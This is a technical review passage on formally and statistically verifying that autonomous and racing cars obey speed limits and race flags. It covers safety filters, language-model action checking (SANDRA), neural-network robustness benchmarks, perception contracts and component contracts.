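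The proof assumes that the car obeys a speed limit. When a car in the model reaches the maximum speed *V*, the model sets its acceleration to zero, so even a network that always chose to accelerate would stay within the limit. The simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range. To prove the limit for the network itself, an engineer would remove this rule from the model and show that

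*v* + *AT* > *V* → the network does not choose "accelerate",

where *A* is the car's acceleration and *T* the longest time between decisions. For a fixed limit, this is easier to check than the distance test. It contains no squared speeds, so most modern network verifiers could handle it.

### Filtering the network's choices

The formula that the networks failed to satisfy can also filter their actions while the car drives. Prebet and colleagues tried one version that replaces a forbidden action with braking and another that interferes less, taking the permitted action that the network rates highest. When the car ahead made emergency stops, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without a filter and in none with either version. With a filter, its average driving score roughly tripled, mainly because runs no longer ended early in a crash.

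A safety filter has to be more trustworthy than the network it checks, so a filter that is itself a trained network needs its own guarantee. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a filter for small racing cars that uses a neural network to judge which states are safe. The network controls acceleration as well as steering, at up to 10 m/s in simulation. On a physical model car, the unfiltered controller collided three times in its first lap.

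Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, use a filter based on reachable sets to check the decisions of a language model. The SANDRA software describes the traffic scene in words and asks the language model for three driving actions, ranked from best to worst. Each action combines a choice of speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a choice of lane. SANDRA translates it into temporal logic, for example

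ACCELERATE = G(*a* > 0.2 m/s²),

and adds three German traffic rules, which cover safe distance, unnecessary braking and the speed limit. It then computes all the states that the car could reach while it obeys the combined formula and avoids the predicted positions of other vehicles. If this set becomes empty within the next few seconds, SANDRA rejects the action and tries the next one. If all three fail, or the language model does not answer in time, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

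If a car is 0.3 m/s below the speed limit and SANDRA checks 1.6 seconds ahead, it rejects the action ACCELERATE. The action requires an acceleration above 0.2 m/s², which would add more than 0.32 m/s in that time, so no trajectory satisfies both the action and the speed limit. At 1 m/s below the limit, SANDRA accepts the action because the car could accelerate gently, but the trajectory planner must then stay inside the computed set. If the limit suddenly drops below the car's current speed, every action fails and the car makes a fail-safe stop, as it does with a literal speed check in the Munich Supervisor.

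SANDRA computes a set slightly larger than the car's true reachable set. If this set is empty, no compliant trajectory exists, but a non-empty set does not prove that there is a compliant trajectory. The guarantee against collisions comes from a fail-safe trajectory that SANDRA computes in parallel. This guarantee also depends on the prediction of other traffic, and holds only if other vehicles obey the assumed traffic rules and motion limits.

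In one test, a car approached an intersection at 7.7 m/s with the instruction "drive faster". The language model GPT-4o first suggested accelerating into the right lane, then changing lanes at constant speed, and finally slowing down in the same lane. Either lane change would have caused a collision. Slowing down passed the collision check but failed once SANDRA added the traffic rules, because the car was too close to the vehicle ahead to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly. The car made a fail-safe stop.

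Lin and colleagues also compared SANDRA with DiLu, an earlier system that drives with a language model but does not formally verify its decisions. The table gives the results from 30 six-second simulated runs in dense four-lane traffic. In both SANDRA columns, SANDRA accounts for every movement that other vehicles could make under its assumptions.

| Result | DiLu | SANDRA without traffic rules | SANDRA with traffic rules |
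|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 53.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Time steps without a collision or rule violation, out of 30 | 8.0 | 14.1 | 20.9 |
| Distance covered in completed runs | 94.8 m | 88.6 m | 70.1 m |
| Time steps spent in a fail-safe action | – | 7.4% | 26.9% |

When SANDRA assumed that other vehicles would hold their speed, one of the 30 runs with traffic rules ended in a collision. With the full set of movements, no run ended in a collision, but the car spent a quarter of its time in fail-safe actions and still broke a rule in almost a third of the time steps. Many runs began with the car too close to the one ahead, so it had to brake first.

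The experiment cannot show whether SANDRA improves compliance with speed limits, because every run obeyed the limit, including all of DiLu's. The check takes the speed limit from the vehicle's surroundings, such as traffic signs, so it would approve speeding if that value were too high.

The check took 0.033 seconds on average, whereas GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer and a smaller model on the local computer took 0.67 seconds. SANDRA could check all twelve possible actions without a language model in less time than either model took to answer, so the language model only ranks the actions by preference. Mentioning the traffic rules in the prompt made little difference, which is a good reason to enforce them in the filter.

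### Testing against temporal rules

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for regulators who cannot inspect a company's network but can record what the car does. The regulator writes requirements in STL, records runs and computes the robustness of each one. The developer uses the results to retrain the network, and the regulator tests it again.

They tried the method on a network that plays the video game Mario Kart. One of the rules was a speed limit of 90 km/h, G(*v* < 90). Before and after retraining, the results were as follows, with margins in km/h:

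| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs within the limit | 30% | 83% |
| Average margin over all runs | −0.13 | 10.08 |
| Average margin of the runs that broke the limit | −11.45 | −5.25 |
| Worst margin | −12 | −10 |

The improvement is large, but 17 per cent of the runs still broke the limit, and the fastest reached 100 km/h. The first average margin, −0.13, looks almost compliant only because slow runs offset the 70 per cent of runs that were speeding, typically by more than 11 km/h.

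The original planner was also easy to improve on, because its training rewarded fast laps and had no penalty for speeding. For the second round, the developers added a speeding penalty and removed lap time from the reward.

Compliance with other rules improved less evenly. One rule required the car to return to the track within 60 time steps of leaving it. Compliance rose from 8 to 99 per cent after retraining, but the worst violation was as bad as before. A rule against accelerating in sharp turns had fewer violations after retraining, but the remaining ones were more severe on average. Sakano and colleagues report an average gain of 43.8 percentage points over six rules, three of them for a small wheeled robot. They seem to have counted a rise from 9 to 36 per cent as 53 points instead of 27. With that corrected, the average is 39.5.

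Standard driving tests may not check speed limits. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that the driving score in Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark for end-to-end networks, leaves out the speed check. A separate efficiency score compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic, so a network that exceeds the speed limit along with nearby traffic can do well on both scores.

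### What sampled runs can guarantee

Even if the retrained Mario Kart network had obeyed the limit in every run, that would not have proved it always does. Sakano and colleagues say that their method does not address rare events or how well the runs cover the possible situations. All the Mario Kart runs used the same empty track.

Statistics can turn such a test into a bound on the violation rate. If a network breaks the limit in a fraction *p* of all runs, the probability of seeing no violation in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

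*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

Suppose a network completes 1,000 runs without speeding. If its true violation rate were 0.3 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.997<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 5 per cent, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. The engineer can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 0.3 per cent. With 100 clean runs, the bound is 3 per cent. To rule out with the same confidence a fault that occurs more than once in ten million runs, like the lost flag message in the earlier example, the engineer would need 30 million clean runs, which would take 85 years at 90 seconds each.

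A similar calculation also works when some runs break the limit. The retrained Mario Kart network broke it in 17 of 100 runs, so the 95 per cent upper bound on its violation rate is about 24 per cent.

The bound holds only if the runs are independent. SANDRA's 30 runs without a collision would give a bound of about 10 per cent, but they cover only ten starting situations, each repeated three times. If the repeats turned out much alike, there would effectively be only ten independent runs, and the bound would be 26 per cent.

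Repeated retraining can also make a test of a learned planner unreliable. A network that breaks a rule in 3 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a 100-run test that allows no violations. If a developer retrains it 20 times without improving it and tests each version, the chance that at least one version passes is 62 per cent. The final version therefore needs a new test that was not used to select it.

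Finally, the bound applies only to runs sampled the same way as the test runs. Prebet and colleagues' second highway network had no crashes in 1,000 runs, so its crash rate from starting states sampled that way was probably below 0.3 per cent. The verification tool still found thousands of states that led to a crash, because it searched the whole permitted range rather than a random sample.

Engineers can also combine a statistical bound with a proof. Geng, Waite and colleagues did this in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) for an F1/10 car that estimates its position from LiDAR with a neural network and steers by a simple fixed rule. They measured the network's error in simulated runs instead of modelling every ray, then computed the reachable set for all errors up to a bound.

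The bound comes from conformal prediction, which ranks recorded errors. If an engineer records the largest error in each of 99 runs, the largest error in the next run has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the fifth-highest recorded value. Geng and colleagues used separate bounds for different parts of the track because most of the error occurs near the corner. Their best results show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls during a five-second run. Most of the calculations took between 150 and 230 hours.

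This car also drives at constant throttle, so the result does not cover speed limits. The ranking argument requires the new run to be *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally likely. If the recorded runs came from a simulator without reflections, a run in a real hallway with shiny walls would violate this condition, and the 95 per cent figure would no longer apply.

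## Perception of limits, flags and the car's own speed

To obey a speed rule, a planner needs the applicable limit or flag, the car's position and its speed. If any of these is wrong, the car can break the limit even when the planner behaves exactly as proved. For speed limits, the only dangerous errors are overestimating the limit and underestimating the car's speed, because they can make the car exceed the limit. The opposite errors make it drive too slowly, which wastes time and may obstruct traffic.

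### Camera, map and radio

A car can learn the limit through three channels, each with its own typical errors:

| Channel | Main advantage | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Shows temporary and electronic signs | Misreads a sign, misses one behind a lorry, or applies one meant for an exit lane |
| Map | Gives the limit long before the sign | Is out of date, or gives the limit of a neighbouring road if the car's position is wrong |
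| Radio | Delivers a flag as a code, with no image to interpret | Delivers it late or not at all; the car may apply it to the wrong zone |

A road car can combine the limits from its camera and its map by obeying the lower one. It then speeds only if both are too high. If each were too high at 1 per cent of signs, independently of the other, this would happen at one sign in 10,000. But at new roadworks the map's limit is always too high, so the combination is no more reliable than the camera alone.

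When flags are sent by radio, the software can use a checksum to discard damaged messages, so it almost never reads a yellow flag as a green one. Messages can still arrive late or get lost, which is why racing software has timeouts for flags. The car must also work out for itself which zone it is in. If its position estimate is 5 metres too far back, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² for a 35 mph pit lane starts to brake 5 metres too late and enters at about 42 mph.

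### Local robustness

Camera software typically finds a sign in the image and labels it with a classifier, a neural network that gives every kind of sign a score and returns the one with the highest. The property that verifiers most often try to prove about a classifier is *local robustness*. A classifier *f* is locally robust at an image *x*<sub>0</sub> with radius ε if

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*<sub>0</sub>) for every image *x* whose pixel values each differ from those of *x*<sub>0</sub> by at most ε.

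Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255. There are too many possible images to test each one. A colour image of 30 × 30 pixels has 2,700 values, and if each can change by at most ε = 1, it can take three levels. That gives 3<sup>2,700</sup> images, a number with almost 1,300 digits.

A verifier instead computes bounds on the scores that hold for all these images at once. Suppose a toy classifier tells a 30 sign from an 80 sign by the brightness of two pixels, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. It has two neurons,

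*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) and *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>).

The score for "30" is *h*<sub>1</sub>, and the score for "80" is *h*<sub>2</sub> + 100. An image with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 100 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 60 gives 160 for "30" and 140 for "80", so the label is "30". The verifier gets a different result for each of three radii:

- With ε = 3, *h*<sub>1</sub> is at least 97 + 57 = 154 and *h*<sub>2</sub> at most 103 − 57 = 46. "30" scores at least 154 and "80" at most 146, which proves robustness.
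- With ε = 8, the same calculation gives at least 144 for "30" and at most 156 for "80", which settles nothing. But these two extremes require *x*<sub>1</sub> to be 92 and 108 at the same time. If the verifier keeps the formulas instead of the numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> cancels out. Both neurons are active throughout, so "30" leads by 2*x*<sub>2</sub> − 100, which is at least 2 × 52 − 100 = 4. The classifier is robust here too.
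- With ε = 15, the pixel *x*<sub>2</sub> can fall to 45. "30" then scores 145 and "80" scores 155, so this image is a counterexample.

In a large network, many neurons are active for some images within the radius and inactive for others. The verifier encloses the output of each such neuron between two straight lines. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into an active and an inactive case and bounds each separately. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the latest neural-network verification competition, combines these two techniques.

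### The traffic-sign benchmark

The competition runs each team's tool on the same problems. One benchmark contains three classifiers for 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They are binarized networks, which restrict most of their weights to +1 and −1 so that they can run on weak hardware. For each network, the benchmark's designers picked three test images at random and set five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15). This makes 45 problems across the three networks, each with a time limit of eight minutes.

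*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that no tool proved robustness in any of the 45 problems. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. The organisers confirm each counterexample by running the network on the altered image, allowing a rounding difference of 0.0001 in the scores, so the 36 failures are faults of the networks rather than the tools. A counterexample for a small radius also counts for every larger one, so it must be possible to change the label of at least five of the nine images without changing any pixel value by more than 3.

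Nine images are a small sample, and tools can do much better on other networks of similar size. On a benchmark of everyday photos in 100 classes, with networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 problems, up from 100 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The benchmark's designers had trained the networks using a verifier's bounds, which makes later proofs easier.

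Training for robustness can greatly reduce accuracy. Another benchmark in the competition includes two networks trained to withstand ε = 8 on small photos in ten classes. They label only about 57 per cent of unaltered photos correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that the correct label is robust for about 35 per cent of the photos. These rates would be too low for a car's sign reader.

A proof's reliability also depends on the tool that produced it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but these tools are not required to supply evidence when they claim that a network is robust. In 2026 the organisers penalised eight of the thirteen tools for incorrect or unsupported answers, including α,β-CROWN, which they penalised only once. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal.

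### Why a robust label can be wrong

A local robustness proof shows that a network's label stays the same when an image is altered slightly, but not that the label is correct. The weakest of the three traffic-sign networks mislabels 18 per cent of unaltered German test images. A robustness proof for one of the mislabelled images would show only that the network gives the same wrong label to slightly altered versions of it.

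The proof also covers only images close to the chosen ones, and a camera on the road also records images unlike these. The two better networks correctly labelled 95 to 96 per cent of German test images but only 82 to 84 per cent of Chinese ones, even though the test included only sign types that both countries use.

The definition of robustness allows a small change to every pixel, but dirt, glare and stickers change a few pixels by a large amount. A strip of black tape on a white sign can lower a pixel value by 200. Raising ε to cover this does not work, because at ε = 128 a uniformly grey image lies within the radius of every sign, and a classifier that was robust at every sign would have to give them all the same label.

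In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3. The camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the car began to accelerate under cruise control.

Verifiers can handle some larger changes if a few numbers describe them. One benchmark in the competition joins a handwriting classifier to a second network that slants the digits. Several tools settled all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to 8. Another benchmark uses a detector for Chinese traffic signs and lets only two inputs vary. Four tools settled all 39 problems, 11 of them with a proof. Such proofs cover only the changes that the model can produce, and these may be tiny. In a benchmark about camera movement, the best tools proved 93 of 100 problems, but the permitted movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre,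 which a car at 30 m/s covers in a third of a microsecond.

### Perception contracts

A proof about the planner needs to know how far perception can be from the truth. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, survey ways to supply this information:

| Technique | Guarantee | Settings of the case studies |
|---|---|---|
| Contract that bounds the perception error | Holds in every run that respects the contract | Lane keeping, landing by camera, formation flight |
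| Confusion matrix turned into probabilities | Probability of a violation, in one study with confidence intervals | Aircraft following a taxiway's centre line, car meeting a pedestrian |
| Automatic derivation of what perception must deliver | Holds in every run that meets the derived conditions | Aircraft on a taxiway |
| Geometric model of camera and scene | Holds in every run of the model | Drone, landing by camera |
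| Neural network that generates the camera images | Holds for the images it can generate | Aircraft on a taxiway |
| Simulation of randomly generated scenes | Statistical | Cars, taxiing aircraft, drones, indoor robots |
| Monitor for the permitted operating conditions | Safety at run time | Cars, taxiing and landing aircraft |

None of these case studies concerns a speed limit or a race flag, but the first two techniques carry over easily.

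A *perception contract* relates the true state *s* to the estimate *s*<sub>est</sub>, for example |*s* − *s*<sub>est</sub>| ≤ *r*. Engineers have to establish both correctness and conformance. *Correctness* means that the rest of the system is safe whenever the contract holds, which they can prove with the methods for hybrid systems. *Conformance* means that the perception software satisfies the contract, and the evidence for this comes from recorded data. Mitra and colleagues point out that a neural-network verifier cannot prove conformance because the true state is not an input of the network. For the same reason, the car cannot simply check the contract while it drives.

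The contract for a sign reader could state that, from a distance *D* before a sign, the reported limit is never above the posted one. The planner's proof determines *D*. A car needs 70 metres to slow from 100 to 80 km/h at 2 m/s², so *D* must be at least that. With the camera that Mitsch and colleagues considered, a sign half a metre wide would span fewer than five pixels at 70 metres. That camera would probably not meet the contract, so the planner would have to brake harder or get the limit from a map.

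If a contract fails in some conditions, engineers can exclude those conditions and try again. One group in the survey found the ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which an automated landing is safe this way. The guarantee then applies only while the light and sun angle stay within those ranges, and only if the recorded data represent those ranges well.

### From a confusion matrix to a probability

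No sign reader is right every time, so a contract without exceptions may be impossible to meet. A *confusion matrix* records how often a classifier gives each label to each kind of sign. In this invented example, it labels 98 per cent of every kind correctly:

| True limit (km/h) | Read as 60 | Read as 80 | Read as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 80 | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 98% |

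Suppose the car always drives at the limit it reads. It speeds after 2 per cent of the 60 signs, 1 per cent of the 80 signs and none of the 100 signs. On a route where half the signs show 60, 30 per cent show 80 and the rest 100, the risk per sign is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1, or 1.3 per cent. Over 20 signs, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.987<sup>20</sup>, or 23 per cent. With the same classifier, the probability falls to 8 per cent on a route where 10 per cent of the signs show 60, 20 per cent show 80 and the rest 100.

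To verify a complete planner, engineers assign the perception system's measured error rates to transitions in a model that also includes the controller and the car's motion. A probabilistic model checker then computes the probability of a violation. Uncertainty in the error rates makes this result uncertain too. For example, five errors in 500 test images suggest an error rate of 1 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 per cent.

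It matters even more whether errors repeat. Suppose a camera takes nine images of each sign, misreads 1 per cent of all images, and the software accepts the majority reading. If every image carries an independent 1 per cent risk, at least five of the nine must go wrong, which has a probability of

126 × 0.01<sup>5</sup> × 0.99<sup>4</sup> ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>

Consider two cameras that each misread 1 per cent of images, in a car that takes a majority vote over nine images of each sign. If the first camera's errors are independent, the vote is wrong with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ (the terms for six or more errors are negligible), and a car that passes 50 signs a day would misread one about every 4,500 years. If the second camera's errors all come from the 1 per cent of signs that are dirty or damaged, and it misreads those signs in all nine images, voting does not help and the car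 misreads a sign about every two days. Both cameras have the same confusion matrix for single images.

Repeated errors account for most of the risk even when they are a small share of all errors. If only a tenth of the errors are repeated, the car still misreads one sign in 1,000, or one every 20 days. A model that draws a new random error for every image leaves out these repeated errors. Mitra and colleagues list this weakness as an open problem because many of the techniques treat each image separately. One remedy is to draw the error once per sign, which requires a confusion matrix that counts signs instead of images.

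### Evidence for each detection

In an approach called certified control, a detector can also send evidence for its result, called a *certificate*, to a small, simpler program called a monitor. The monitor checks whether the certificate supports the result, so only the monitor needs verification.

Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, tried certified control on three railway signs. One means stop and the other two permit the train to pass. All three show two semicircles and differ only in their angle, which is 0, 45 or 90 degrees. The certificate consists of the image, the claimed sign and the box around it. The monitor cuts out the box, looks for outlines, and accepts the sign if it finds two separate shapes of similar size whose angle is within 18 degrees of the expected one. The three ranges of angles do not overlap, so the monitor cannot accept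 the same pair of shapes as two different signs.

They ran three sizes of the detector YOLOv8 on 28,283 generated images with 43,638 signs:

| Detector | False detections, without → with monitor | Correct detections, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 → 2 | 25,514 → 21,714 |
| Small | 3,545 → 3 | 26,790 → 22,831 |
| Medium | 5,944 → 0 | 22,728 → 20,460 |

The monitor removed almost all false detections, but also 10 to 15 per cent of the correct ones. It takes 0.7 milliseconds per sign. The images were made by pasting a few pictures of signs onto railway scenes, so results may be worse on real signs. Roßbach and Leuschel have not yet verified the monitor itself, and their printed specification first needs a correction, because it compares the area of a shape with the height of the image, when it should presumably use the height of the shape.

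A follow-up study shows that rejecting a correct detection can be dangerous. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, connected the detector and the monitor to a formal model of a train in a shunting yard. They also added a "shield", a rule that knows where the signals stand and stops the train if the detector finds none there. Each entry gives the share of 500 simulated runs without a dangerous situation and the average distance travelled, in the model's units:

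| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Without shield | 100% safe, distance 6.4 | 63.2% safe, distance 221.2 |
| With shield | 82.8% safe, distance 247.8 | 63.0% safe, distance 216.8 |

The perfect score in the first cell is worthless, because false stop signals halted the train almost immediately. With the shield in place, adding the monitor made the train less safe. In some runs, the detector correctly recognised a permission signal and then its change back to stop, but the monitor rejected the second detection and the train drove past the stop signal. When Gruteser and colleagues exempted stop signals from the check, 80.4 per cent of runs were safe. That was 12 fewer safe runs than without the monitor, a difference that could be due to chance.

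For speed signs, this suggests requiring evidence only before the car raises its limit. A false 30 sign may then slow the car needlessly, but the monitor can never reject a genuine lower limit. The evidence for an 8 could be its two enclosed areas. A 3 has none, even with its middle bar lengthened, so a check of this kind should have rejected the reading of 85 in McAfee's experiment.

A second sensor can also supply evidence. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor, tried on a model car, that compares the objects a camera and a LiDAR report in the area ahead of the car. The two sensors can agree and both be wrong. A LiDAR can also confirm that there is a sign at the roadside but provide little evidence about the number on it.

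### How fast the car is going

A car typically estimates its speed from wheel rotation, satellite signals and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation. An estimate from any of these sources can be too low.

A braking wheel turns more slowly than the car moves, a difference known as slip, so a speed measured from the wheels is too low. With 10 per cent slip, a car braking for a yellow flag has a measured speed of 65 mph while it is still doing 65/0.9, or 72 mph. If the wheels lock, the measured speed is zero. Race cars brake close to the limit of their grip, and the racing software of Lambertini and colleagues treats brake slip as excessive only above 50 per cent, the point at which the measured speed is half the true speed. When wheels spin under acceleration, the measured speed is too high, so the error does not cause the car to exceed the speed limit.

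Wheel slip doesn't affect the speed measured by a satellite receiver, but the receiver can lose its signal under bridges, in tunnels or beside grandstands. During an outage, the car can estimate its speed by adding up the accelerations from its IMU, but a constant error in acceleration becomes a growing error in speed. If the software misjudges the slope of the car by one degree, gravity adds an error of 0.17 m/s² to the acceleration. The resulting speed error is less than 0.1 m/s after half a second, but after ten seconds it reaches 1.7 m/s (6 km/h) and the position is wrong by 8.5 metres.

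The IMU can also fail. In the Abu Dhabi final of November 2025, Unimore's car received faulty IMU readings for about half a second on its tenth lap, which corrupted its estimates of forward and sideways speed. A module that monitors stability then reduced how hard the car would brake while cornering in that part of the track. Lambertini and colleagues count this as a success because the car dealt with the fault without human help. But the module adjusts its settings only when the car leaves a section of track, and the changes take effect on the next lap, so it did not correct the speed estimates during the fault. The module averages sideways speed over half a second to ignore brief disturbances, and this fault lasted long enough to fill that window.

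If the true speed can be up to *e* above the measured speed, even a planner with a perfect controller must aim for at most *v*<sub>max</sub> − *e*, as in the earlier formula for sensor and controller error. If it aimed 0.1 m/s higher, an error of *e* would put the car 0.1 m/s over the limit.

The bound can vary. If slip can reach 10 per cent and the car measures its speed only from its wheels, a 65 mph limit allows a measured speed of at most 58.5 mph. During a satellite outage the bound grows, so the permitted speed must fall. With an initial error of 0.1 m/s and the slope error above, a car in a 35 mph pit lane may drive at no more than 31 mph after ten seconds without a signal.

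Braking for a lower limit *u* at position *L* requires a margin for position as well. With a position error of at most *e*<sub>x</sub>, the invariant from the proofs about motion becomes

*v*<sub>measured</sub> + *e* ≤ *u* or (*v*<sub>measured</sub> + *e*)² − *u*² ≤ 2*b*(*L* − *x*<sub>measured</sub> − *e*<sub>x</sub>).

A car slowing from 170 to 65 mph at 10 m/s² must start braking about 10 metres earlier to allow for errors of 1 m/s in its estimated speed and 2 metres in its estimated position.

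An error bound large enough to cover a rare sensor fault would slow the car on every lap. Engineers can instead take the median of three speed measurements. If at least two are within *e* of the true speed, so is the median, however wrong the third is. This works only if the measurements do not fail together. The median of several wheel speeds gives little protection under braking, because all the wheels slip at once.

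## Joining the proofs, and the gaps that remain

A planner's proof may assume that the measured speed is within 0.5 m/s of the true speed, but someone has to establish that bound for the sensors. Engineers track such dependencies with contracts. A *contract* for a component is a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* is the assumption about the component's surroundings and *G* is the guarantee it provides. The component satisfies the contract if *A* → *G* holds in every run, so *G* may fail in runs where *A* is false.

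Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, use two conditions for combining component contracts into a contract for the whole system:

- If all the components satisfy their contracts, the system satisfies its own.
- Each component's assumption follows from the system's assumption and the contracts of the other components.

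These conditions rule out circular arguments. Suppose the trajectory planner guarantees a smooth plan if the car stays close to the plan, and the controller guarantees that the car stays close if the plan is smooth. If the plan is jagged and the car is far from it, both assumptions are false, so both contracts still hold. The two contracts alone therefore don't prove that the plan is smooth or that the car stays close to it. Engineers can break the circle by letting the planner assume only that the car was close to the plan at the previous step. If the car starts close to the plan, both guarantees then follow for every later step by induction.

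### From race control to the brakes

In the earlier yellow-flag example, a car travelling at 170 mph (76 m/s) had 5.2 seconds to slow to the limit of 65 mph (29 m/s), given a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 10 m/s². Meeting that deadline depends on a chain of components. On the car that Harder and colleagues describe, a radio receives the flag and puts it on the CAN bus, the network that connects the car's electronic units. A program then converts it into a message in ROS 2, a framework through which a robot's programs exchange data.

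In the table, each component gets a contract and a share of the 0.5 seconds. The figures are illustrative.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | The car is never out of coverage for longer than 10 s | A flag reaches the car within 10 s of sending | Counted separately |
| Flag decoder | The flag message arrives undamaged | The mission planner gets the flag that race control sent | 0.10 s |
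| Mission planner | The flag it gets is correct | The maximum speed is 29 m/s while the flag is yellow | 0.05 s |
| Trajectory planner | The maximum speed it gets is correct | The plan brakes at 10 m/s² to 28 m/s and stays there | 0.04 s |
| Controller | The measured speed is within 0.5 m/s of the true speed, and the brakes respond | It requests this braking until the car is at or below 29 m/s, then keeps it there | 0.02 s |
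| Brakes | Discs and tyres are warm, and the car is on a dry straight | The car slows at 10 m/s² or more on request | 0.20 s |
| Links between programs | The computer is not overloaded | Every message arrives unaltered | 0.09 s in total |

On the TII EuroRacing car, the trajectory planner runs every 20 milliseconds and the controller every 10. A message that just misses one run waits almost a full period for the next, and the calculation may take another period, so the delay in the table is two periods for each program.

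The proof adds three delays. The flag reaches the car within 10 seconds of being sent, and the car is braking at 10 m/s² or more within another 0.5 seconds. If the car's top speed is 76 m/s, it is going no faster than that when braking starts, even if it accelerated before then. The controller keeps requesting braking while the speed is above 29 m/s, so the speed falls to 29 m/s within (76 − 29)/10 = 4.7 seconds and stays at or below it. The car therefore complies within 5.2 seconds of receiving the flag, and within 15.2 seconds of the flag being sent, unless race control withdraws it first.

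No component guarantees the assumptions about radio coverage, undamaged messages, the speed measurement, the car's top speed, the load on the computer, warm discs and tyres, and a dry, straight track. Together they form the assumption of the system's own contract, and the track, the sensors and the team have to satisfy them.

### Breaking one contract at a time

Each row of the next table breaks one contract and leaves the others intact.

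| Broken contract | Example | Result | What remains true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | No flag arrives for 25 s | The car races on | It complies within 5.2 s of any flag that does arrive |
| Flag decoder | It reports yellow as green | The car never brakes | It obeys the green-flag limit |
| Mission planner | It restores an old maximum of 170 mph | The car speeds up again | The plan obeys the maximum it is given |
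| Trajectory planner | It takes 0.30 s instead of 0.04 s | The car complies after about 5.5 s | It still slows to 29 m/s |
| Controller | It settles 2 m/s above the plan | The car stays at 30 m/s (67 mph) | It obeys a limit of 30 m/s |
| Brakes | They deliver 8 m/s² | The car complies after 6.4 s | It still slows to 29 m/s |
| Links | They lose the new maximum speed | The car never brakes | It follows the old plan correctly |

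A wrong quantity changes only a number in the conclusion, so engineers can prove the deadline using symbols for the delay and the braking rate. When a test shows weaker brakes, they insert the new value and get a new deadline without a new proof. Wrong or missing information invalidates the conclusion, and guarding against lost information requires other measures, such as repeated messages or a timeout.

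The car can also break the speed limit when every component satisfies its contract. The brakes' contract guarantees deceleration of 10 m/s² only on warm tyres, and on cold tyres the car may slow at only 6 m/s². The fault then lies in the system's assumption that the tyres are warm.

### VIVAS: finding the component that failed

VIVAS, a framework developed with European Space Agency funding, tests driving software that is too complex to prove correct. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta describe its design and first large driving tests in a journal article, *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*. They modelled a three-lane motorway with the car under test in the middle lane and two other cars around it. A scenario consists of two successive arrangements of the other cars, for instance one car ahead in the left lane and later directly in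 front of the car under test.

For each scenario, a model checker tries to prove that it cannot occur. Any counterexample is a sequence of manoeuvres that produces the scenario, and VIVAS translates it into commands for the driving simulator CARLA. A monitor then checks the recorded run against formulas in temporal logic.

Goyal and colleagues selected 144 of 4,096 possible scenarios. They tested four AI driving programs on each scenario, in four kinds of weather and from three starting positions, which made 1,728 runs per program. The table includes only crashes in which the car hit a vehicle in front.

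| Driving program | Runs with a crash | Runs that missed the destination | Scenarios reproduced, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 253 | 229 | 90 |
| TCP | 19 | 1,020 | 64 |
| TF++ | 228 | 230 | 86 |
| LAV | 222 | 743 | 35 |

TCP crashed least because it stopped whenever another car approached in a neighbouring lane, and it missed its destination in 59 per cent of runs. It would have ranked first under a requirement that only forbids crashes. The last column shows how far the model differed from the simulator. The test cars' speed fluctuated by up to 1 m/s, so the other cars often failed to reach their intended positions. Some simulated cars also braked at up to 15 m/s², far harder than the model assumed.

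A crash count does not show which component failed, so Goyal and colleagues added contracts in their other study. The driving program as a whole must brake whenever a car ahead is closer than the braking distance plus one metre. Perception must put other cars in the correct lane and locate them to within two metres. Control must brake whenever the perceived positions indicate danger. Further contracts describe the physics of the road and exclude dangerous cut-ins by other cars. A model checker proved in a few seconds that these contracts together rule out a crash.

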